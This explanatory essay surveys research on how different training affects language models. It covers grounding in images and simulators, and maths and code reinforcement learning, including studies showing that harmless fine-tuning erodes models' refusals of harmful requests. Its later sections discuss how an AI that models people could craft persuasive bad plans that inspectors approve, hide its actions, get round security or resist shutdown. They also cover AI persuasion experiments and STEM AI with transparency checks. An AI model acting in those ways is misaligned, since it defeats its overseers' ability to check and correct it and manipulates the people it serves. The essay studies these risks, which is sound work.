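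The vision models had learned from images without captions, so they could not add extra language data. Bylinina combined each of three vision models with three vocabulary sizes and compared the resulting nine models with otherwise identical ones that started from random vectors.

The visual start raised accuracy on a test of knowledge about object properties by an average of 1.30 percentage points, and all nine models improved. On the main grammar test, some models did slightly better and others slightly worse, and the average change was close to zero. This makes sense because pictures show properties of objects, such as the color of a banana, but not the order of words in a sentence.

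She then built a larger test of colour, material, size and shape, in which a model had to prefer a sentence such as "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". In three runs, the model with the visual start finished 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points ahead. It was ahead by the time it had read a million words and stayed ahead until the end, unlike the temporary gains that Hu and colleagues describe. This is the clearest sign in these studies that visual information can speed up learning from text, though the effect is small and concerns what things look like.

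Knowledge about people did not benefit. In an appendix, Bylinina breaks down the results of a basic world knowledge test by subject. Scores on questions about number rose by an average of 6.53 points. Scores on social relations rose by only 0.32, with five of the nine models doing better than their counterparts. Scores fell by 0.76 on social interactions and by 1.42 on the social properties of people, and most of the models did worse on both. I wouldn't read much into the falls, because models of this size tend to score near chance on this test. The best entry in the 2024 BabyLM contest reached only 58.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

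The gain on visible properties is also hard to explain. People tend to label pictures with common words, which a model learns better anyway. In the two most frequent groups of words in the new test, both nouns had a visual start in 726 pairs, and only three pairs included a noun without one. When Bylinina adjusted for frequency, pairs with visual starts gained 1.2 points and the others gained 1.0. So the visual start seems to have helped the model as a whole, but she can't show that a picture of a particular object, such as a cucumber, helped it learn about that object.

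She tried to settle this by generating artificial pictures for 1,155 rarer words. Using the pictures to set the words' starting vectors gave no benefit. But the image generator had put about six of the words into each scene, so their starting vectors were nearly identical, and the test could not have distinguished the words.

### Acting instead of watching

All of these models received their material passively. An older line of work measured how much practice an agent needs when it acts. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) built a flat world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes, and gave the agent instructions in a small subset of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The agent saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. The researchers chose this plain world over a realistic house because measuring sample efficiency takes many training runs, and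 each run would have needed far more computing in a three-dimensional simulator.

The researchers defined sample efficiency as the number of demonstrations or attempts an agent needs to succeed 99% of the time. A program that could already solve the tasks provided the demonstrations. The agent needed 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations to learn to reach a red ball in a room with some grey boxes. It needed 148,000 to 193,000 to learn to go to whichever object the instruction named, even though an average demonstration was only five moves long. Learning that second task by trial and error took about a million attempts. They concluded that a human teacher would be practical only if efficiency improved at least a thousandfold.

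Interaction did help in one respect. When the teacher chose new demonstrations from tasks the agent had just failed, the agent needed fewer than 1,900 demonstrations for the red ball task, and roughly half to two thirds of the usual number for two harder tasks. This gain came from having a teacher who responds to the learner. It has little to do with the setting of rooms and balls, since a mathematics tutor can also concentrate on the problems a pupil gets wrong.

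Whether earlier practice helped depended on what the agent had practised. Without any, the agent needed between 341,000 and 409,000 demonstrations to learn to find a named object in a maze of rooms. It needed about half as many if it had first learned to find named objects in a single room, but more if it had first learned to move around the maze without having to understand instructions. These counts leave out the demonstrations used in the earlier task, so the overall saving is smaller.

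The counts depend on the learner as much as on the world. Two years later, *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three minor changes to the agent's network and left the world unchanged. Learning by trial and error became up to three times as efficient, and the success rate of imitation learning on the hardest level rose from 77% to 90.4%. These agents also started with no knowledge of English. A current language model has been trained on many uses of "next to" before it enters a simulated room, so the old counts can't be used to estimate how much training it would need.

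Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, started with language models already trained on a lot of text. They used VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, to produce two kinds of experience. For the first, a planning program searched for a way to reach a goal, such as setting a table with a plate and a fork. It earned 2 points when it achieved part of the goal and lost 0.1 at every step, which discouraged pointless actions. For the second, simulated people wandered and moved objects at random while the simulator recorded where everything went.

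The researchers turned these records into written exercises. A model had to write a plan for a chore, name the chore from a plan, count the objects in a place, or list the rooms an object had passed through. They wanted to teach this without damaging what the model already knew, so they trained it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda \sum_i F_i h_i^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_V$ is the model's error on the household exercises, $h_i$ is how far training has moved the $i$-th number inside the model, and $F_i$ estimates how much the model's earlier skill at predicting text depends on that number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize such changes. The model is therefore freer to change the parts that matter least for its general use of language.

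GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, improved from 30% to 67% on counting objects. Its score for tracing an object's path rose from 34 to 99 out of 100, while ChatGPT at the time scored 60. GPT-J's predictions of ordinary text got only slightly worse. The researchers reported an average gain of 64% over the original scores on 18 tasks, some of which had not appeared in training.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that acting in a house made them possible. A planning program and some randomly moving agents did the acting, and the language models were only trained on written accounts of it. A short script that generated sentences about apples and kitchens might have taught the counting just as well, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't give any model an equal amount of training on mathematics, so its results don't show which kind of practice is faster.

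Another experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that the gains came largely from rehearsing particular exercises. They removed one type of exercise at a time from the training of a smaller model, GPT-Neo. The model scored 86 on tracing objects when it had practiced that skill, but only 30, about where it had started, when it hadn't. If the gains had come mostly from general experience of a household, dropping one exercise should not have erased the improvement in the matching skill. Counting was an exception, because it improved more when the researchers left out the counting exercises.

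Later work has tested a related idea, that a model would learn language better by using it with somebody, but the results so far are poor. BabyLM ran a track for models trained through interaction, and according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, none of that track's entries outperformed the models in the main track. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes one attempt, in which researchers fine-tuned a small model using scores for its conversational replies. The best version reached 56% on the main grammar test, compared with 72% for the contest's baseline. The model had also scored badly before this fine-tuning, so the feedback probably didn't cause the gap, but it didn't close the gap either. The fine-tuned versions did better than the baseline at keeping track of things mentioned in a text, with a top score of 36% against 28%.

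### How quickly an agent learns what people approve of

Unlike these experiments, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) measured how fast a system learns human values. It tested whether an agent learns people's moral judgments faster if it already groups actions the way people do. In the paper's example, a robot assistant is scolded for taking some candy. If the robot recognizes that taking candy is similar to other kinds of theft, it can avoid those too without trying each one first.

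The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected people's ratings of how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. They also obtained similarity scores for the same actions from 16 models that turn text into vectors and from four GPT models. An agent's representation of how the actions relate was one such set of similarities, and it stayed fixed throughout.

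The learning task was a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the agent chose one of ten actions and got a reward close to that action's human moral rating. To decide, it drew a plausible rating for each action from its current estimates and chose the action with the highest, so it sometimes tried actions whose ratings were still uncertain. It trained for up to 1,000 rounds on 25 of the 50 actions. Then the researchers stopped its learning and had it choose among the other 25.

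Similarity helps because the agent uses what it has tried to predict what it hasn't. In a simplified version of the researchers' analysis, the agent has tried two actions, with ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, and predicts the rating of a new one as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{s\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + t}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the new action to each of the others, and $t$ is the similarity between those two. Suppose that 0 is a neutral rating, that stealing candy and stealing a bicycle both got −40, and that $t$ is 0.6. If the agent rates stealing a purse as 0.8 similar to both, it predicts −40. If it sees a similarity of only 0.2, it predicts −10 and is much more likely to try it.

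The experiment supported this. Agents whose similarities were closer to people's earned higher average rewards and chose fewer actions that people rated below 50 out of 100, both while learning and on the unfamiliar actions. Wynn and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty. For judgments of how difficult an action is, however, human-like similarities made no significant difference on unfamiliar actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. As a check, they also rewarded agents for the length of each description in characters, and human similarities were not the best guide to that.

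The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The language models differed in size, age and training data as well as in how humanlike their similarities were, and any of these differences could have contributed to the results. In a simulation, the researchers varied only the similarities by gradually corrupting a perfect set, and performance fell as expected. But they had built the perfect set from the moral scores themselves, so an agent given the uncorrupted set began with a strong hint about which actions deserved the same score. The human data are also narrow, since all 50 actions came from the justice category of an existing collection and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

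Even a stronger result would not show that training in a human-like environment gives a model more human-like representations. Wynn and colleagues tested whether such representations help, and their models got them from text. Nobody trained one model among simulated people and another on algebra to compare how human-like their representations became. Models trained mostly on text already come fairly close to people's ratings of words on social and moral dimensions, so a simulated society may not add much.

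The agents also learned what people approve of because approval earned them rewards. If the researchers had reversed the rewards, so that the worst actions earned the most, the same human-like similarities would have helped the agents find those actions sooner.

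## What training on mathematics and code carries over to

Wynn and colleagues had to collect people's moral ratings for their agents to learn from. In training on mathematics and code, a program supplies the reward and can score any number of attempts without human ratings. The exercises contain little or nothing about people, so their relevance to human concerns depends on what carries over. Researchers have measured how this training changes a model's skill at other tasks and how readily the model helps someone do harm.

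### How a program marks the work

A typical exercise comes from GSM8K, a collection of more than 7,400 school maths problems. Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to say how many she sold altogether. The model writes several solutions, and a program checks whether the final number in each is 72. Training then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones. For code, the program runs what the model wrote and checks the output. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

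Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the goal of this training as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $f(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty for drifting. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. They show that the ideal policy takes each approach $r$ to a problem with probability

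$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

where $g(r)$ is the approach's chance of success. Suppose a model is equally likely to try two approaches, which succeed 90% and 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the formula favours the better one by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. An approach with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. This fits the evidence, cited in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), that such training may work less by adding knowledge than by activating or rearranging abilities the model already has.

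The reward is exact and quick to compute, which is why the method scales so well. Nobody disputes that the answer is 72, whereas two people may disagree about which of two replies to a grieving friend is better, and each needs time to read both. Mathematics is also one of the few subjects in which developers can produce long pieces of reasoning in bulk and check the conclusions. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 72 through two errors that cancel out earns the full reward.

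The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. This method treats one solution as the right one even when several would work.

### Gains and losses on other tasks

Two studies from July 2025 examined whether training a model on mathematics improves its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download) that other developers had trained to reason. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical questions) and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions.

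To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests $B_g$, they averaged the relative gains over the scores before training:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|} \sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

The index for the low-reasoning tests is then

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

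and there is a matching index for other reasoning. A positive value means that scores outside mathematics rose along with those in it. Models trained by RL consistently had higher values than models trained by imitation, whose index for the low-reasoning tests was often negative.

Those models also differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL. Two others learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, one with that model's long "thinking" included and one without.

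The RL copy's four mathematics scores rose from 13.0 to 55.7 (a relative gain of 3.28), from 9.3 to 38.0 (3.09), from 60.4 to 87.8 (0.45) and from 27.9 to 33.8 (0.21). These gains average 1.76. The relative gains on the low-reasoning tests were 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, averaging 0.52. Dividing the second average by the first and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 29.3.

That number depends heavily on one test. The gain of 1.82 is for conversation, where the score rose from a very low 10.0 to 28.2, and without it the index would be below 5. The index can also mislead because it divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there produces an extreme value. The index was −41.2 for the copy that imitated long thinking and −250.2 for the other, which had gained very little in mathematics but lost less on the low-reasoning tests, an average of 45% compared with 65%. The test scores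 themselves are a better guide than the index.

| Test | Before | RL | Imitation with thinking | Imitation without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

The RL copy beat the better of the two copies trained by imitation by 22.9 points on conversation and 27.7 on following instructions. On instructions, RL raised the original score by only 0.8 points, so nearly all of the gap comes from imitation lowering the score. The planning scores also need caution, because all three copies jumped from about 11% to more than 65%. This suggests that the starting model often failed to give an answer in the expected form, and that any training in answering questions would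 have helped.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. The RL copy's output probabilities stayed much closer to the original's. Its internal representations also moved less on mathematics, by an average of 8.5, compared with 19.2 for imitation with thinking. On the low-reasoning tests, the shifts were nearly the same, at 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for imitation, although the two copies' average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. So the internal measurements don't explain the loss on the tests where it was greatest.

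Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching mathematics on 13 tests, eight of them tests of general reasoning. Training on short worked solutions generalized poorly. Adding them to Mistral-7B's training raised its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 40.7 to 72.4, but the model did worse on six of the eight general tests than a copy given only general conversation data. More pre-training on mathematical text improved one model on six of the eight general tests and another on only four.

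Training on long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the work, had a different effect. LIMO, a model trained on just 817 such examples, improved on its starting scores by 10.2% on graduate-level science questions and by 11.8% on a logic test. RL on mathematics also improved general reasoning. Zhou and colleagues noticed that training on long solutions made the models' answers longer in other subjects too, so the models apparently carried over a habit of working at length.

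The two studies used different tests, which may explain why they seem to disagree about imitation. Both models that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation also improved on average at reasoning outside mathematics. Their large drops in performance were on tasks that need little reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues mostly did not test. LIMO also started from a model that already followed instructions, and its training used very few examples.

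Neither study measured anything close to human concerns. The nearest measure is perhaps WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. All five models that Zhou and colleagues list with extra mathematics or science scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower on it than their counterparts. The loss is small and the test is narrow, but these results give no reason to think that practice in mathematics teaches a model about people.

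### Readier to help with harmful requests

Developers train most assistants to refuse requests for help with fraud or violence. Several groups have found that further training on harmless material weakens these refusals. The material contains no bad behaviour to copy, so this effect differs from cases of reward hacking in which a model learns to cheat and the cheating spreads to other conduct.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, named the effect reasoning-induced misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and tested each on 300 harmful requests before and after. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. After training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics exercises, the share of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.3 points for Mistral-7B,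 but four models changed by less than 1 point. Training on either of two smaller sets of exercises raised the average by about 1 point.

Yan and colleagues suggest that harder exercises do more damage. But GSM8K has about 15 times as many examples as either of the other sets, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

They repeated the test with two other kinds of reasoning data. PrOntoQA contains logic puzzles about invented creatures, with statements such as "Each zumpus is an impus". StrategyQA contains common-sense questions about real facts, such as whether mixed martial arts owes anything to the games in the Roman Colosseum. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for four of the models on three collections of harmful requests.

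| Training data | HEx-PHI (300 requests) | HarmBench (200) | AgentHarm (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | +6.5 | +5.6 | +3.9 |
| PrOntoQA, invented logic | +5.8 | +10.3 | +10.9 |
| StrategyQA, common sense | +3.1 | +5.2 | +4.9 |

The most abstract material did the most damage on two of the three collections. But questions about the real world did about as much damage as mathematics on HarmBench and slightly more on AgentHarm. These differences are unstable, since a single request in AgentHarm changes the score by almost 2 points. StrategyQA also has a model answer written questions rather than act in an environment. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that material about human life would leave a model's conduct intact.

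*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from training on long solutions. The starting model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 test questions. After training on 1,000 worked examples, mostly mathematics, the version called s1.1 gave harmful answers to 60.4% of them, while its average score on three reasoning tests rose from 40.8 to 63.4. For LIMO, whose general reasoning had improved after training on 817 examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 29.5%. The test questions probably range from grave to trivial, since the paper illustrates a harmful answer with a model explaining a Spanish swear word.

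Huang and colleagues then tried to make s1.1 safer by training it on 1,000 safety examples. When the examples paired harmful questions with blunt refusals, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but reasoning scores fell by 30.9 points, below their level before any reasoning training. Examples that included reasoning before a safe answer lowered the scores by only 7.1 points, but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning the safety tax.

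### How much of the damage comes from mathematics

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so a control is needed to show that mathematics causes the rise in harmful responses. Yan and colleagues made one by keeping the stories in GSM8K and replacing the questions. For example, the model had to say what Natalia sold, which it could copy from the story, rather than work out how many clips she sold. Across the eight models, training on the new questions lowered the share of harmful responses by an average of 0.05 points, while training on the original problems raised it by 5.27.

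The average change after the copying exercise is near zero because the share fell for six models but rose by 7.2 and 13.3 points for the two made by Mistral. The original problems raised it by 11.3 and 16.6 points for those two, so most of the damage to them occurred even without any mathematics. Still, the original problems left all eight models worse off than the copying exercise did, by 3.3 to 10.9 points. That gap is the best available estimate of what mathematical reasoning adds in this experiment, although the copied answers were also much shorter.

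According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on just 100 ordinary instructions and answers made models comply with more than 52% of the requests in HEx-PHI, even when the examples were the 100 that conflicted least with the models' safety training. The researchers changed all of the models' weights, whereas Yan and colleagues trained only small added modules, which may be one reason Yan and colleagues found much smaller effects.

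*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares training on three harmless subjects. Two models complied with more harmful requests whether they were trained on GSM8K maths problems, code, or SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable. SST2 had this effect even though it concerns human opinion. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of two other models, though less than training on openly harmful data did.

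Training on mathematics seems to have its own effect in some models, beyond the damage that almost any fine-tuning can do. A developer who trained an assistant in a simulated household might see its refusals weaken just as much. Xiang and colleagues tested whether their household exercises had harmed a model's command of ordinary language, but not whether they had changed its conduct.

### Models that still recognise harm

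One explanation for the extra damage is that models pick up careless habits of reasoning. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the solutions to GSM8K problems in two styles, with similar length and the same correct answers. One style involved looking for easy confirmation, relying on familiar patterns and doing only part of what the problem required. The other avoided these habits. A program that checks only the final answer would have marked both versions correct. Training on the careless style increased harmful responses in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the careful style reduced them in five of the eight.

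Another explanation is that refusals and mathematics use some of the same parts of the network, so training for one can impair the other. Yan and colleagues found that the parts most active in refusals also contribute to mathematics.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what this training damages. They fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After the training, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones 98% of the time. Such a classifier could no longer predict better than chance whether the model would refuse, as it could before the training. The training therefore preserved the models' knowledge of which requests were harmful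 but not their conduct, though their earlier refusals had not proved that they cared.

In August 2026 Zhu and colleagues proposed a remedy that works during the training. They estimated a direction in the model's internal activity that separates refusing from complying, then added a penalty for moving along it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

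Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the model's ordinary error on the reasoning examples, $d_\ell$ is how far training has moved layer $\ell$ of the network along that direction, $M$ is a chosen set of layers and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. Xiang and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect their models' general use of language, but this one protects a single kind of behaviour.

| Model and measure | Before | After reasoning training | With the penalty |
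|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 7B, harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 3B, graduate science questions | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B, graduate science questions | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty undid the harm but lowered scores on the science questions by a few points. Scores on competition mathematics varied too much between runs to show clearly whether the penalty raised or lowered them.

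Zhu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the problem elsewhere and mostly failed. They counted it as present only if safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. By that definition, it did not appear in either of two runs with a larger Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, in models from two other families, or in the 3B model when it trained on a different set of mathematics problems. In some of these cases the definition was not met because reasoning got worse, which is not reassuring. Still, the results show that the effect depends on the model and the data, and that no single figure for the damage will apply generally.

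### Whether reinforcement learning avoids the damage

Most of these results come from training by imitation. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, RL disturbed other skills much less than imitation did. Cho and colleagues tested models trained by RL on mathematics or code with five collections of harmful prompts, and report that the models stayed as safe as before or became safer.

They also offer a proof. Let $s$ be the chance that an approach to a prompt is safe, and let $w = e^{g/\beta}$ be the factor by which training favours it. The change in safety is then at most

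$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures whether safe approaches succeed more or less often than unsafe ones. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

The proof is correct for the idealised case, but its assumption is disputed. Yan and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, found safety and reasoning entangled inside their models. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the answer to each prompt separately. In a real network the same weights produce every answer, so training on an example about hair clips can change the response to a request about fraud.

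Yong and Bach (2025) report evidence against the claim in *Self-Jailbreaking*. Across a range of models, harmless training in mathematics, code or similar subjects raised compliance with 313 harmful requests from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. Some of the affected models were trained only by RL, including the one Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring, since Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or more on a five-point scale. RL probably does less damage than imitation on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

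Yong and Bach found the damage easy to prevent. They retrained one 7-billion-parameter model from its starting point, mixing as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety into its 1,000 other examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues had found their safety tax, a loss of reasoning ability, when they added safety examples after the reasoning training, to larger models. Mixing the two kinds of material from the start may therefore avoid much of that loss, though none of these studies compared the two schedules on the same model.

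### The comparison nobody has made

None of the studies described so far trains two matched copies of a model, one in a human-like environment and the other on formal problems, and then scores both on human values. The question can't be settled without that comparison, because an advocate of human-like training can point out that training on mathematics damages refusals, and a supporter of STEM AI, the proposal to keep material about people out of training, can reply that training on film reviews does damage too.

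The existing experiments show what a fair version would require. Both copies should learn by the same method, because the choice between RL and imitation changed instruction-following scores by 27.7 points even when the mathematics problems were identical. They should also have equal amounts of training and tasks of similar length. A third copy should practise something undemanding, like saying what Natalia sold, so that the researchers can subtract the effect of fine-tuning itself. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on several families of models, since the same exercises improved the conduct of some and worsened that of others.

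The scoring should separate knowledge from conduct. Refusals alone are a poor measure of human values, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Each copy should also predict how people would judge an action, and then be tested on a case like the insurance seller's, where acting against people's needs earns a reward.

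## The case for an AI that never learns about people

Some safety researchers would rather keep an AI system ignorant of people than teach it to understand them. Manipulating people requires knowing things such as what they fear and whom they trust, and a system that has never learned these things can't exploit them. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest version of this argument. Most practical safety research at the time relied on human models because it trained systems on people's feedback or behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on designs that don't use such models, though they didn't consider their arguments decisive.

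### Inspecting the work of a system that knows its inspectors

Advocates of this approach worry most that people will find it harder to check the work of a system that understands them. Suppose a city wants a powerful AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first test the system on invented cities, and it produces plans that look sensible, with supporting arguments and statistics. The engineers can only judge whether a plan looks good to them, which may differ from whether it does what the city wants. If the system knows nothing about people, it can't aim for the engineers' approval, so a plan that looks good probably is good. But a system that has learned what people approve of may have found a plan that appeals to the engineers more than it helps passengers.

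An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, the engineers approve 90% of the good ones, and they mistakenly approve a share $a$ of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times a} = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + a}$$

If the engineers let through one bad plan in ten, an approved plan has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad plans persuasive and the engineers let through six in ten, the chance falls to 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student gets better at past papers, the mark becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

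Keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't entirely remove the problem. When engineers reject a bad plan, they adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may keep a version whose faults they happen not to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection for unnoticed faults is weaker, because it happens only when somebody revises the system.

One objection is that the inspection tests whether a plan fits human preferences, so any system that passes must know something about them. That is true of public transport, since nobody can design a good bus route without knowing that passengers dislike waiting. But that knowledge is different from knowing what a tired engineer overlooks on page 90.

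### When something goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers with a correct theory of how to make AI safe might still make ordinary programming mistakes when implementing it. The system's behaviour would then depend on its knowledge in ways the developers hadn't intended, and knowledge of people allows for worse behaviour than knowledge of puzzles. In their toy example, a reversed sign flips the system's goal. A puzzle solver would then avoid solving puzzles, but a system built to give people what they value would pursue whatever they most want to avoid.

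Developers don't normally write human values down as a formula with a sign in front, but OpenAI made a small version of this mistake when it was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings. A bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by the end of training the model was writing nothing else, in fluent English. The harm was trivial, but the model could only go wrong in this way because its reward recorded what people disapproved of.

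A mistake could also leave a system pursuing aims that its operators would reject. It might then hide what it was doing, get round their security or talk them out of switching it off. A good understanding of human psychology would make all of this easier.

The argument about threats is less convincing. If a system protects what people value, a hostile party can pressure it by threatening those things, much as a kidnapper can pressure a parent. But a system that cares about nothing people value is hardly an improvement, and any agent with goals is vulnerable to threats.

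The remaining two arguments depend on how closely a model of a person resembles a person. A system that predicts in enough detail how somebody would react to torture might create something that suffers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". People also make plans and pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may develop a component that does the same, with goals its designers never chose. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to that second danger.

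### How persuasive language models already are

Of these dangers, manipulation is the easiest to study with current systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each group of persuaders raised agreement than the control conversation did.

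| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. In the two experiments with online workers and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

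In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, when participants made a new decision about donating, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

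These results show that language models can be very persuasive, but they don't show that the models won by understanding people better. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also closely predicted how persuasive it was. The models seem to have won mainly because they could supply more information.

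Still, a model restricted to human speed did as well as coached elite debaters, and a system that knew nothing about people could not have held the conversations. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the experiments measure ability and don't show whether a model would manipulate anyone unprompted.

Participants could also barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information, which bears more directly on the worry about inspection. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Engineers reviewing a transport plan would have more time and expertise than people in an online chat, but they would also have a much longer document to check.

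### Training only on science and mathematics

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes how developers might build an AI that does not model humans. Under this proposal, called STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a network, to make sure the model considered nothing outside these subjects.

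Garrabrant later came to think the best reason for drawing the line there was that, with enough research, inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. He had much less hope that they could tell whether a system that reasons about people is trying to help them or to manipulate them. For example, if an assistant's internal activity shows that it expects a customer to be upset by the price, it might be preparing to break the news gently or to hide the price. A ban on all reasoning about people would exclude much harmless thought, but inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing it.

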